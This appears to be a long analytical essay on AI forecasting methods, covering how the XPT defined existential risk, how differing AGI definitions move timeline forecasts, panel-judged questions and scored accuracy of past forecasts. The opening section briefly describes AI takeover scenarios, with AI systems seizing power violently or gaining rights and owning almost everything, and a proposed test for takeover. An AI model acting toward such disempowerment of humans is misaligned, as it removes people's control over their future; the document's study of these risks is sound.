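The XPT has "existential risk" in its name, but its headline questions were about mass death. An FRI researcher who had not helped write the questions guessed, in reply to a reader, that the organisers chose catastrophe and extinction because they are easier to operationalise. Many people who worry about AI worry at least as much that humans will permanently lose control of their future, whether or not most people die.

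A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the adversarial collaboration estimated that the study's definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes they expected from AI takeover. In one of their scenarios, AI systems seize power violently and kill hundreds of millions of people, but leave the rest alive in a booming economy. In another, AI systems win legal rights, compete peacefully and end up owning almost everything. Neither would push the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion.

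FRI replied that it had wanted a definition closer to Ord's but had struggled to write satisfying resolution criteria for a permanent dystopia or the loss of humanity's potential. Its concerned advisers had thought that extinction and collapse would cover enough of the risk. This defence is reasonable, but the definition FRI chose is precise and still can't be checked, because nobody will be able to confirm that the population stayed below a million for a million years. If a question about 2100 doesn't have to be resolvable in practice, the difficulty of resolving it is a weaker reason for leaving out disempowerment.

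The omission affects the estimates. The concerned group's median rose from 20% to 35% when the study counted a halved population and very low wellbeing, and even that list leaves out a takeover in which people remain numerous and fairly content. ESPAI's question includes disempowerment but combines it with extinction, so its results don't give a separate probability for each.

FRI's closest question to one about disempowerment asked when AI will displace humans as the main force shaping the future. FRI accepts that this was highly imperfect, since it would also count a world in which people happily chose to defer to AI advisers. A proper disempowerment question would probably raise the sceptics' estimates, because it would remove one of their main arguments, that killing everyone is very hard. But the median sceptic did not expect displacement of any kind until 2450, and three of the eleven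 said it would never happen, so the two sides would probably remain far apart on the risk this century.

The commenter suggested testing for takeover by asking whether the AI systems in control could easily kill or torture humans if they wanted to, and FRI called this test helpful. The commenter would also require that people had not intended these systems to succeed them, or would regret the choice if they understood it better. Forecasters can understand this question, but resolving it would require someone to judge what the systems were able to do and what people would have wanted, which a census can't measure.

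## Forecasts of AGI under different definitions

Forecasts of when AI will match people at work, like forecasts of harm, depend on how that event is defined. Forecasters in 2026 put "AGI", or something close to it, anywhere from 2027 to 2050. Part of that range comes from disagreement about how fast AI will improve, and the rest from people using similar names for different events.

Three groups of forecasters cover most of the range. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked LEAP's panel its AGI question in the survey's eighth wave, in April and May. The AI Futures Project, a small research group that published the scenario "AI 2027" in 2025, forecasts steps in the automation of AI research and often revises its dates. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave dates in August, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave new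 ones in November. The investor Nathan Benaich publishes the State of AI Report, an annual review of the field with forecasts for the coming year. The last forecast in its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) reads, in full, "AGI 2027."

| Forecasters | Event | Assumption | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, April–May | Most of the panel agrees that an AI on sale beats the 90th-percentile professional on 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | It happens before 2100 (80% likely) | Median 2050 |
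| LEAP superforecasters, April–May | The same | The same (80% likely) | Median 2047 |
| AI Futures Project, August | Automated Coder: the leading AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than its coding AI | Development goes as fast as is technically feasible | Medians of November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030 (three authors) |
| AI Futures Project, November | Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human ones without AI | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Likely in 2027 |
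| AI Futures Project, November | Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI): better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | The same | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| State of AI Report, October | "AGI", undefined | None stated | 2027 |

The Automated Coder milestone covers software engineering at one company, while LEAP's definition of AGI covers every mainly non-physical occupation. Someone could consistently expect an Automated Coder in 2028 and LEAP's AGI in the 2050s.

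### LEAP's 2050 without the assumption

The experts' median date of 2050 assumes that the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert thinks is 80% likely. Under the same assumption, the experts gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039. Multiplying these probabilities by 80% removes the assumption, which lowers the chance to 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050 and moves the median date to about 2057.

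| Chance that the panel has agreed by | 2039 | 2050 | 2065 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If it agrees before 2100 | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Overall | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, halfway between its values for 2050 and 2065. This may happen a year or so before 2057, because the widening gaps between the experts' dates suggest that the chance rises faster just after 2050 than just before 2065.

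The correction grows quickly as confidence that AGI will arrive this century falls. Someone who kept the experts' three dates but gave AGI a 95% chance before 2100 would have an overall median date of about 2052. With a 60% chance, the median would be about 2077. Below 50%, there would be no median date this century.

The figure of 2057 is also approximate because the expert with the median probability may not be the one with the median date, and people who doubt that AGI will come this century may also expect it later if it does come. FRI could avoid the problem by calculating each panellist's overall date and taking the median of those. For superforecasters, who also gave 80%, the overall median would be about 2054 if their later dates are spread out like the experts'.

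### The Automated Coder and what follows it

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) says an Automated Coder exists once an AI company "would rather lay off all of their human software engineers" than stop using AI for software engineering. No company is likely to face that choice. A company could meet the definition and still keep every engineer, because people and AI together may do better than either alone. So the forecast date for an Automated Coder is not the date when human programming is expected to end.

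Kokotajlo's median for this milestone was late 2029 at the start of 2026, mid-2028 in April and November 2027 in August. Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030 and then to January 2030.

A simple version of the August calculation starts from uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2 and thought an Automated Coder would correspond to 20. He expected uplift minus one, the gain from using AI, to double every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 would take about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. His published median is earlier because it also draws on a fuller model and two other methods, one of which uses time horizons.

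In the fuller model, the median threshold for an Automated Coder is an uplift of 32. Using 32 in the simple calculation delays the date by less than four months. When a quantity grows exponentially and fast, raising the threshold adds only a short delay, so the exact definition matters little.

The November forecasts have the same feature. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI itself was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even their model's most aggressive August forecast gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and their various estimation methods all give dates between February 2027 and mid-2028.

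Lifland and colleagues forecast TED-AI so soon afterwards that its loose definition makes little difference to their dates. In April, TED-AI meant an AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all *cognitive* tasks. In November, they described it once as better than top experts at virtually all tasks and once as able to automate all white-collar work. Someone who expects the last few kinds of office work to take decades to automate would give very different dates for these definitions.

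### A date with no definition

The State of AI Report's page does not define AGI, set a threshold for it or name a judge for its 2027 forecast. The page's other eight forecasts for 2027 name events that a reader could look for, such as a US state obliging businesses to honour cancellation requests from consumers' AI agents. Benaich (2026), in *State of AI Report 2026*, summarises the whole report and does not define AGI either. Lee (2026), in the Korean article *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks whether anyone can grade the AGI forecast and finds only one reason for it on the report's explanatory page, that AI is advancing very fast.

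The State of AI Report (2026) says in a review of its past forecasts that "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast". "AGI 2027" cannot be wrong on time until someone specifies what has to happen. The report grades its own forecasts a year later, so its authors will be free to choose a meaning for AGI after seeing what happened in 2027. They could not do that with an earlier forecast about shopping by AI agents, which specified that a major retailer would get more than 5% of its online sales this way and that spending on AI agent advertising would reach $5 billion. People did begin to buy things through agents, but the authors could establish neither figure and recorded a miss.

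Lee defends leaving AGI undefined on the grounds that people disagree about what it is and that the choice of definition largely determines the forecast. A strict definition like LEAP's gives a late date, while a loose one allows the claim that AGI is already here. Leaving the term open might therefore be more honest, but the same reasoning better supports publishing a date under each of several definitions, as the AI Futures Project does.

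Sometimes an outsider supplies the definition a forecast lacks. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* turned this into a precise event and put its probability at about 6%. That estimate applies to Redwood's version of the event, and Anthropic could say it meant something else.

Statements by company leaders raise the same difficulty. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* cites three from around the start of 2025. Sam Altman of OpenAI was confident that his company knew how to build AGI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought AGI was probably three to five years away, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected a "country of geniuses in a data centre" within two or three years. Altman's statement contains no date. Amodei's description sets a higher bar than the definition of AGI used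 by Sarma and colleagues, which only requires a system to do most economically valuable work as well as people.

### Which parts of a definition move the date

Forecasts seem to depend most on the share of work that machines must be able to do. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports a survey of people who attended AI conferences in summer 2018. The survey avoided the term AGI and asked when AI could do 50%, 90% or 99% of the tasks humans are paid to do, at least as well as a typical person. Some versions of the question let many narrow systems share the work, and others required a single broad system to do it all. Of 406 people invited, 164 finished the survey. The table gives the median answers for when the chance of reaching each threshold would be 50%.

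| Share of paid human tasks | Many narrow systems | One broad system |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 years (2028) | not asked |
| 90% | 25 years (2043) | 32.5 years (about 2050) |
| 99% | 50 years (2068) | 50 years (2068) |

Respondents expected going from 90% to 99% of tasks to take as long as reaching 90%. Requiring one broad system added seven and a half years to the forecast for 90% of tasks but didn't change the forecast for 99%. The same people answered every version, so differences between groups can't explain these gaps. But the questions came in rising order, which may have encouraged people to name a later date each time.

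Raising the share also increased the number of people who thought the event would never happen. Gruetzemacher and colleagues counted any answer above 5,000 years as "never". Five respondents gave such an answer for the 50% version and 15 did for the 99% versions. The researchers left these answers out of the numerical analysis, so the study's dates are conditional on the event happening, in much the same way as LEAP's.

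These results are a reason to be careful with words like "most" and "every". In the 2018 answers, the forecast dates for machines doing half of all tasks and 99% of them were forty years apart. Sarma and colleagues treat AGI as they define it as related to HLMI, which requires machines to do every task, and they quote the HLMI date of 2047 alongside forecasts for looser milestones.

Cost probably matters much less. LEAP's definition allows an AI to cost up to five times as much as a person. Benaich cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the cost of achieving a given benchmark score has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. At that rate, a system that costs five times as much as a person would cost the same as the person after about eight months. Prices for long and difficult jobs may fall more slowly than prices for benchmark answers. Even if costs only halved each year,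 requiring AI to cost no more than human labour would push a forecast in the 2050s back by little more than two years.

The effect of reliability is harder to estimate. LEAP's definition states no error rate, so panellists had to decide whether an AI that is usually better than a professional, but sometimes fails badly, "outperforms" one. Kokotajlo's April revision gives a partial measure. He cut the time horizon he thinks an Automated Coder needs, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one. At the four-month doubling time he assumed, this brings that milestone forward by only about six months. But a company might accept failure on one task in five from a tool whose output people check, and refuse it from a machine that works alone.

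These forecasts do not isolate the effect of physical work. LEAP's question excludes it, and both ESPAI questions include it. If physical work were the main obstacle, LEAP's date should be earlier than both of ESPAI's, but its overall median of about 2057 falls between the HLMI date of 2047 and the full-automation date of 2116. LEAP's definition is also easier to meet than HLMI because it lets machines fail at a tenth of the tasks and cost more than people. It is harder to meet because the system must be on sale, beat the 90th-percentile professional and convince a majority of the panel. Those conditions seem unlikely to add more than ten years, especially as forecasters had generally moved towards earlier dates since 2023. The differences between the dates probably also reflect who was asked, the form of the question and how the answers were combined. A clean test would split the panel at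 random and ask one half LEAP's question with physical occupations included and the other half the same question without them.

AI may not be widely used until years after it becomes able to do the work. According to Lockwood, who collects such predictions, Amodei said in 2026 that he expected AI to be technically able to do most or all jobs in much less than five years, and to take another one to five years to spread into white-collar work. In 2018, the median respondent to a survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues thought that AI could already do 21.5% of all paid human tasks, although it was doing far less than that. Either many capable systems were going unused or respondents interpreted "feasible" broadly.

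Sarma and colleagues separate three targets for a forecast: capability, deployment and the transformation of society. Experts' answers in LEAP suggest that transformation need not come last. FRI also asked how AI would rank by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, on which the writer Nate Silver grades technologies by their effect on society. Experts gave, on average, a 35% chance that AI would rank with agriculture or higher, but their median answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Averages and medians are not strictly comparable, and a few confident people may have raised the average. Still, many experts seem to think that AI could change society profoundly without meeting LEAP's definition of AGI, so people preparing for social upheaval should not wait for the AGI date.

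### Who answers

The AI Futures Project gives a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028, while the forecasts of LEAP's experts imply a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Different definitions explain little of this gap. TED-AI must beat top experts at virtually all tasks, so it would also beat 90th-percentile professionals at 90% of their office work, as LEAP's definition requires. It could fail LEAP's test only if its owner didn't sell it, if it cost more than five times as much as a person, or if the panel was slow to agree that it qualified.

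Some of this gap comes from timing, because LEAP's panel answered six months before the November update and the AI Futures Project's dates changed substantially in between. The project's forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, while LEAP's panellists could allow for regulation or a pause.

Much of the remaining difference probably comes from who is forecasting. LEAP's experts include economists and policy specialists as well as computer scientists, while the AI Futures Project publishes the views of a few authors who study fast AI progress. Even those authors disagree when they use the same definition. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that an Automated Coder would exist by April 2030, while Lifland gave a 90% chance that one would exist by October 2070.

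Gruetzemacher and colleagues found a similar effect with a fixed questionnaire. Attendees of a joint conference on human-level AI, which included the annual AGI conference, gave earlier dates and narrower ranges than attendees of two mainstream AI conferences. The difference was statistically significant for every milestone, and may arise because people who expect human-level AI soon are more likely to attend a conference about it. Recruitment can have the same effect on a forecasting survey. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, respondents came mainly from the social media followers and newsletter readers of AI Digest, a website about AI progress, and tended to expect powerful AI fairly soon.

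Whether the public forecasts earlier or later dates than specialists varies between surveys. Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite a survey by Toby Walsh in which two groups of experts gave median dates of 2065 and 2061 for human-level AI, while readers of an online article about a poker-playing AI gave 2039. On LEAP, the public expected the slowest progress. The median forecast for when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success was 2037 among the public, 2030 among experts and 2028 among superforecasters.

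In the LEAP answers, the median expert put the eight-hour software milestone in 2030 and AGI, if it comes this century, in 2050. That twenty-year gap between events is larger than the seven-year gap between experts and the public. But software tasks and AGI are very different, so this rough comparison doesn't show how much of the gap between forecasts for two definitions of AGI comes from the wording.

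To separate the effect of the definitions from the effect of who is forecasting, FRI and the AI Futures Project could answer each other's questions in the same month, under the same assumption about slowdowns. LEAP's panel would forecast the Automated Coder and TED-AI, and the project's forecasters would forecast LEAP's AGI. FRI should assign each panellist one definition at random, so that nobody adjusts one answer to fit another. If LEAP's experts put TED-AI in the 2040s or later, differences between the two groups of forecasters account for most of the present gap. If they put it around 2030, the requirements for a sale, a price and a panel majority delay LEAP's AGI far more than they appear to.

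## Questions settled by a future panel or a named judge

A majority of the panel will settle LEAP's AGI question, because no statistics agency will ever announce that AI has matched people across all office work. Researchers call it intersubjective resolution when a group's stated opinion settles a question that no external fact can settle. This method gives a vague event a countable outcome, but each forecast then combines a belief about what AI will be able to do with a belief about how the judges will describe it.

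### Rewarding accuracy without an outcome

FRI needs questions it can settle because it pays prizes for accuracy. Murphy and colleagues describe three ways of settling LEAP's questions. FRI will use good data where they exist, as they do for the number of jobs in an occupation. If the data turn out to be missing, panellists will give their best estimate of the true value on the resolution date. For some future questions, FRI may score each forecast against the other panellists' forecasts instead of an outcome.

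The XPT's reciprocal scoring takes this last approach. Suppose a participant has to predict the median forecast of a group of careful people she can't consult, who have the same evidence and the same reasons to think hard about it. Her best guess at their answer will usually be her own best estimate of the truth, so she does well by working on the question itself.

This reasoning fails if Ann thinks the group is biased. If she puts a risk at 5% but expects the superforecasters to say 0.5%, she should predict 0.5%. The XPT recorded her own forecast separately from her predictions of others' forecasts, so the two could differ.

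FRI can score forecasts of a future vote against an actual count, so LEAP's paper fairly lists one such vote under "ground truth". The count is still of opinions, so Connacher Murphy, the paper's first author, was also fair in later defending the same question as an appeal to intersubjective resolution.

### Nick Bostrom as the judge

In one XPT question, FRI made Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), the sole judge of whether AGI exists. The question asked for the probability that he would affirm this by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, compared the median answers with those from a follow-up survey that asked directly for the probability of AGI by 2070.

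| Event | Superforecasters | All experts |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% |
| AGI exists by 2070 (asked directly) | 13% | 25% |

The superforecasters' answers look inconsistent. They thought it more likely that Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists than that AGI would exist by 2070. A straight line between their 2050 and 2100 answers about Bostrom gives about a 42% chance that he affirms it by 2070, more than three times their direct forecast for AGI existing by then. Someone who held both views, and was sure that Bostrom would recognise AGI when it came, would have to believe that if AGI did not exist by 2070, there was a one in three chance he would say it did.

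That could be a reasonable view if Bostrom's standard for AGI is lower than the follow-up survey's. The survey counted AGI as existing only if cheap AI could fully substitute for human labour or was transforming the world to a comparable degree.

The two sets of answers were also collected under different conditions. About 30 superforecasters answered the Bostrom question, after months of discussion and with prizes at stake. The direct question received 78 answers from superforecasters, without prizes or discussion. Forecasters were inconsistent even when no judge was involved. In the follow-up survey, about 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least an even chance by 2070, but about 38% agreed that it would arise within the next 50 years.

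A single judge may also die before giving a verdict. Bostrom, born in 1973, would be 77 in 2050 and 127 in 2100, but superforecasters' probability rose by 54 points between those two dates. Presumably they treated him as a stand-in for informed opinion or expected someone to replace him.

Naming a judge did not bring the AI experts into agreement either. Only five of them answered the question, and the spread of their forecasts tripled during the tournament, while the superforecasters' spread fell by 42%. With only five experts, one person changing their forecast could explain the increase.

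As an alternative, FRI asked when a single system would pass four tests, including a two-hour Turing test against hostile questioners and learning the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play. Superforecasters' median date was 2060. A straight line between their Bostrom forecasts reaches 50% in about 2077, so they seem to have thought that a system could pass all four tests without being AGI. A judge can consider what the tests miss, but the forecast then depends on that person's standards, which may change.

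### Forecasting a share of votes

In LEAP's first survey, in summer 2025, FRI used the panel as the judge. Participants read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030, whether or not anyone had put those abilities to use. The descriptions run to more than two pages, and some of the details follow.

| | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
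| Freelance software jobs | AI handles about half of those that take a person eight hours | AI handles almost all that take up to five days | No human freelancer outperforms AI |
| Fiction | Decent short stories, but novels need heavy rewriting | Novels that a mainstream publisher would release after normal editing | Novels good enough for a Pulitzer Prize |
| Household robots | Load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do so in any US home as fast as most people | Work in any home in the world and fix the plumbing |

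Participants then forecast "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario as the best match for the general level of AI progress. FRI plans to hold the vote in December 2030. On average, experts expected 28% of the panel to choose slow progress and 23% to choose rapid progress, which leaves 49% for moderate.

When FRI published these results in November 2025, it wrote in the main text that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. But FRI had asked what share of a vote the scenario would get, not how likely it was. A footnote described a third quantity, the probability that panellists would choose each scenario.

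Yarrow Bouchard, who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticised the question in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*. She first complained that the reported results left out the words "best matching". On 20 November she added a more serious objection, that a predicted vote share is not a probability. A forecast that Joe Biden would win 55% of the vote did not mean he had a 55% chance of becoming president. The pseudonymous writer titotal raised the argument with FRI, and by 2 December FRI had corrected the text. The report now states that the average expert "thinks that 23% of LEAP panelists will say" AI is closest to the rapid scenario.

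The two quantities can be far apart, as in this example adapted from titotal. A forecaster gives rapid progress a 23% chance. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to vote "rapid". If it doesn't, she still expects 20% to vote that way, because some panellists will be easily impressed. She has to enter one number for the share of "rapid" votes, and her best choice depends on how FRI scores it.

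If FRI scores by squared error, she should enter the probability-weighted average of the two possible shares, which is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36.1%. If it scores by absolute error (the distance between the forecast and the outcome), she should enter her median, which is 20% because she thinks there is a 77% chance that the share will be exactly that. The table gives her expected penalties, with errors in percentage points.

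| Her answer | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,127 | 16.1 |
| 23% | 1,039 | 17.7 |
| 36.1% | 868 | 24.8 |

Her actual probability of rapid progress, 23%, is not the best answer under either rule. Murphy and colleagues say that LEAP scores forecasts of this type by squared error, so she should have entered 36%.

We can use the same arithmetic to work backwards from an expert's answer to the chance of rapid progress it implies. Suppose the average expert gave the answer that minimizes expected squared error, which is the share of the panel they expected to vote "rapid". If they expected 90% of the panel to vote "rapid" in a rapid world and 20% in any other, their answer of 23% implies only a 4% chance of rapid progress. If they expected 90% and 5%, it implies 21%, and if they expected 60% and 5%, it implies 33%. FRI didn't ask participants how reliable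 they expected the panel to be, so we can't tell which figure applies.

Bouchard also compared the question to asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull has erupted. The true share will be close to 0% or 100%, so she argued that someone who thinks an eruption is 51% likely should answer 100%. That is the best answer if forecasts are scored by absolute error. Under squared error the best answer is 51%, which is the probability FRI would want. FRI's method therefore works if the judges will all agree, but FRI chose a panel because they may well disagree about AI.

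Very few respondents can have done this calculation, since the median expert spent 44 minutes on the whole survey, which had several other questions. David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part, said in the discussion that he had misread the question as asking for the chance that a scenario would win the most votes. He had cited the result to Bouchard as a reason to change her forecast, and he largely withdrew that advice. If some participants entered a probability and others a vote share, the 23% average mixes two quantities, and the corrected sentence describes only one of them.

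FRI defended asking about the panel instead of the participant's own view on the grounds that a vote can be scored, whereas in 2030 people may still disagree about which scenario came true. Ezra Karger of FRI added that even if a stubborn panellist might call any future "rapid", it is still useful to know what he expects his colleagues to say. That is a good reason to ask about the vote, but readers can't infer the panellist's own belief from his answer, and the first version of the report had presented the answers as beliefs.

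Karger also thought the error had little effect on the paper's five main findings, each of which rests on several pieces of evidence. This is fair, since most of LEAP's questions concern quantities such as electricity use or work hours. But the 23% figure was the paper's main evidence that experts expect slower progress in general capabilities than the heads of AI companies do, and it is easy to quote.

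### Three scenarios with nothing below them

Bouchard also complained that the scenarios start at "slow progress", which she considered close to AGI already, with no option for anything less. She worried that this would pull answers upwards. This concern would apply even if everyone had understood the vote.

In 2005, Craig Fox and Robert Clemen found that people asked to divide 100% among several categories tend to start from an even split and adjust too little. People's answers therefore depend on how the researcher divides up the possibilities, an effect called partition dependence.

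A panellist might, on reflection, put 10% on rapid progress, 30% on moderate progress and 60% on slow progress or anything less. If she adjusts only halfway from an even split among these three options, she will enter about 22%, 32% and 47%. If the form adds a fourth option for progress below the slow scenario, she will start from 25% each and enter 17.5% for rapid, 27.5% for moderate and a total of 55% for the two lowest options. The three-option form therefore makes her appear to expect faster AI progress, even though her view is the same in both cases.

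Murphy replied for FRI that "best matching" covers worlds with less progress than the slow scenario, since slow would still be the closest match, and that the panel could understand this. He is right that the categories cover these worlds, but partition dependence also affects people who know that the categories cover every possibility, so his reply doesn't rule it out.

He also said that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already been achieved. Another commenter, Toby Crisford, found this hard to believe. As he read it, the scenario had AI fully automating half of all freelance software jobs of under eight hours and matching a competent human assistant on any task of under an hour. People who disagree this much about present capabilities can give the same answer while expecting very different things. Crisford suggested defining slow progress as no significant improvement on 2025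 and asking separately how capable current systems are. FRI had tested versions with a section on current capabilities but was wary of lengthening the survey, because tired respondents give worse answers.

How difficult the slow scenario is to reach is debatable. Bouchard noted that Metaculus put the arrival of a reliable, general household robot in mid-2032, more than a year after the scenario's deadline. But the scenario allows robots that are slower than people, need occasional help and work only in some homes, which is a much easier standard. The software requirement already looks modest. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that in May 2026 one model had an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a skilled person about three hours. The requirement of "half of all jobs" is closer to a 50% success rate, at which a model can manage longer tasks, so AI had probably come close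 to the eight-hour mark more than four years before the deadline.

Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a large grant to FRI, argued that the answers were reassuring. If most experts had thought the slow scenario too ambitious, they would have expected it to win far more than 28% of the vote. Bouchard answered that if the slow scenario had received 95%, someone could have said that respondents had not been misled by the framing. Since either result could be read as reassuring, the answers can't show whether the framing affected them. Only a comparison between two versions of the question could.

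One pattern in the results fits partition dependence. The average share forecast for the rapid scenario was 14% among superforecasters, 23% among experts and 26% among the public. Superforecasters, who have the most practice at forecasting, were furthest from an even split of 33%, and the public was nearest. The public expected less progress than experts in 71% of LEAP's comparisons, so its higher figure here is surprising unless the form of the question affected it. The public could also have misread the question or believed that panellists are easily impressed.

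Murphy said FRI was including tests of framing in LEAP and would share more about them. FRI's announcement of the panel's eighth wave doesn't mention any such test, although in that wave FRI returned to the rapid scenario and asked when it would arrive. FRI could run a simple test by showing half the panel the original three options and the other half a version with a fourth, lower option. With about 170 experts in each half, the test could probably detect a shift of around five points in the average.

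### Asking about beliefs and votes separately

titotal proposed replacing the single question with three:

- What chance do you give to slow, moderate and rapid progress?
- What is the chance that each scenario will be the panel's most common choice?
- If progress really is rapid, what percentage of the panel will say so? (The same question would then be repeated for the other scenarios.)

These questions separate what a panellist believes about AI from what she believes about her colleagues. The woman in the example would answer 23% when asked about her own belief and 90% when asked about the panel's vote in a rapid world.

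The extra questions would make the survey longer and weaken panellists' incentives. Each panellist would enter nine numbers instead of three, after reading the same long descriptions. FRI could never score the question about belief. It already accepts this for the Technological Richter Scale, where it told panellists that the question would not be resolved and offered ten $200 prizes for the best explanations. The question about votes in a rapid world is also hard to score, because someone would first have to decide whether progress was rapid, which the vote was meant to settle. titotal's wording leaves this to each panellist's judgement, so FRI would have to ask them again in 2030.

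titotal accepted that FRI could drop one of the questions about the panel to save time. The one about the panel's most common choice is the better one to keep. It asks for a probability, as LEAP's later AGI question does, and FRI can score it as soon as it has counted the votes. In the example, "rapid" wins with 90% of the votes if progress is rapid. If progress is not rapid, it gets 20% and loses, because the other 80% is split between only two options. The forecaster's answer would therefore be 23%, the same as her belief. The two answers would come apart if she expected a close vote or thought that most of the panel would get it wrong.

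## What scored forecasts show

Some questions in past AI surveys and tournaments have passed their resolution dates and could be settled by test scores, competition results or company figures, without a panel's vote. Forecasts on these questions show how well people predict AI developments when there is little room to dispute the outcome.

### The first results from the XPT

In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which scored participants' 2022 forecasts on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. These questions covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons.

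Three of the AI questions were about the best score AI systems would reach on a published test, and a fourth was about the year an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for secondary school students. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual result. The experts here are AI specialists.

| Question | What settled it | Superforecasters | Experts |
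|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (school competition problems) | Best AI score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) | Best AI score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | Best AI score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| IMO gold medal | Gold-level result in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred. The experts did better on every question, and their 43.5% for QuALITY was hardly a mistake. But on the IMO question they did only slightly better than the superforecasters. If it had been a plain yes-or-no question, the experts' Brier score would have been 0.84 and the superforecasters' 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible.

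The four results aren't independent, because the same general improvement in language models raised all the scores. Someone who underestimated that improvement would have missed all four questions, so the results are closer to one large error than to four separate ones. Treating them as independent would make the combination look too unlikely, at about 1 in 32,000 based on the superforecasters' forecasts and about 1 in 500 based on the experts'.

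Both groups overestimated progress on climate technology, the opposite of their mistake on AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, when the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The experts expected more technical change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

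This may partly explain why the groups had similar accuracy overall. The most and least accurate groups of XPT participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which is not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the third percentile.

Individual superforecasters and experts did not beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. FRI explains that these algorithms did well because many of the questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median was slightly more accurate than the no-change algorithm, though the evidence for this is weak, and it did not beat the trend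 algorithm.

The forecasts were poor even though the AI questions were about as precise as forecasting questions get. Forecasters were predicting test scores, so they didn't have to decide what "AI goes badly" means. A precise rule makes errors easy to see afterwards, but it doesn't help forecasters judge how fast AI will improve.

### The longest task by the end of 2026

FRI's newer panel, LEAP, made the same kind of error over a much shorter period. In the survey that opened on 20 April 2026, panellists forecast the longest software task that any AI model would complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. FRI gave a baseline of 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

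On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This already exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of December. The other two medians were less than half an hour above METR's figure, with more than seven months left in the year.

Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between 20 April and 31 December is one doubling about every seven months. At one doubling every four months, the pace Kokotajlo assumed that April, the horizon would have reached 6.4 hours. So the median panellist expected progress to slow down, but it had been speeding up. According to a post in tdo's (2025) *tdko's Shortform*, METR measured OpenAI's GPT-5 at 25 minutes on the 80% standard in summer 2025. Growing from that to 3 hours 6 minutes in about nine months takes one doubling about every three months.

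The baseline may also have lowered the forecasts. The form listed the record as 1.5 hours, but Anthropic had announced Mythos in April, so some panellists were probably forecasting a level for December that an existing model could already reach.

By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) had reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models at 50% success, on new and harder tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The 80% horizon is always shorter. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, about five and a half times its 80% horizon. At that ratio, a model with a 27-hour horizon at 50% would have an 80% horizon of nearly five hours, well above all three medians. This conversion is rough because METR has changed the set of tasks, which may have changed the ratio.

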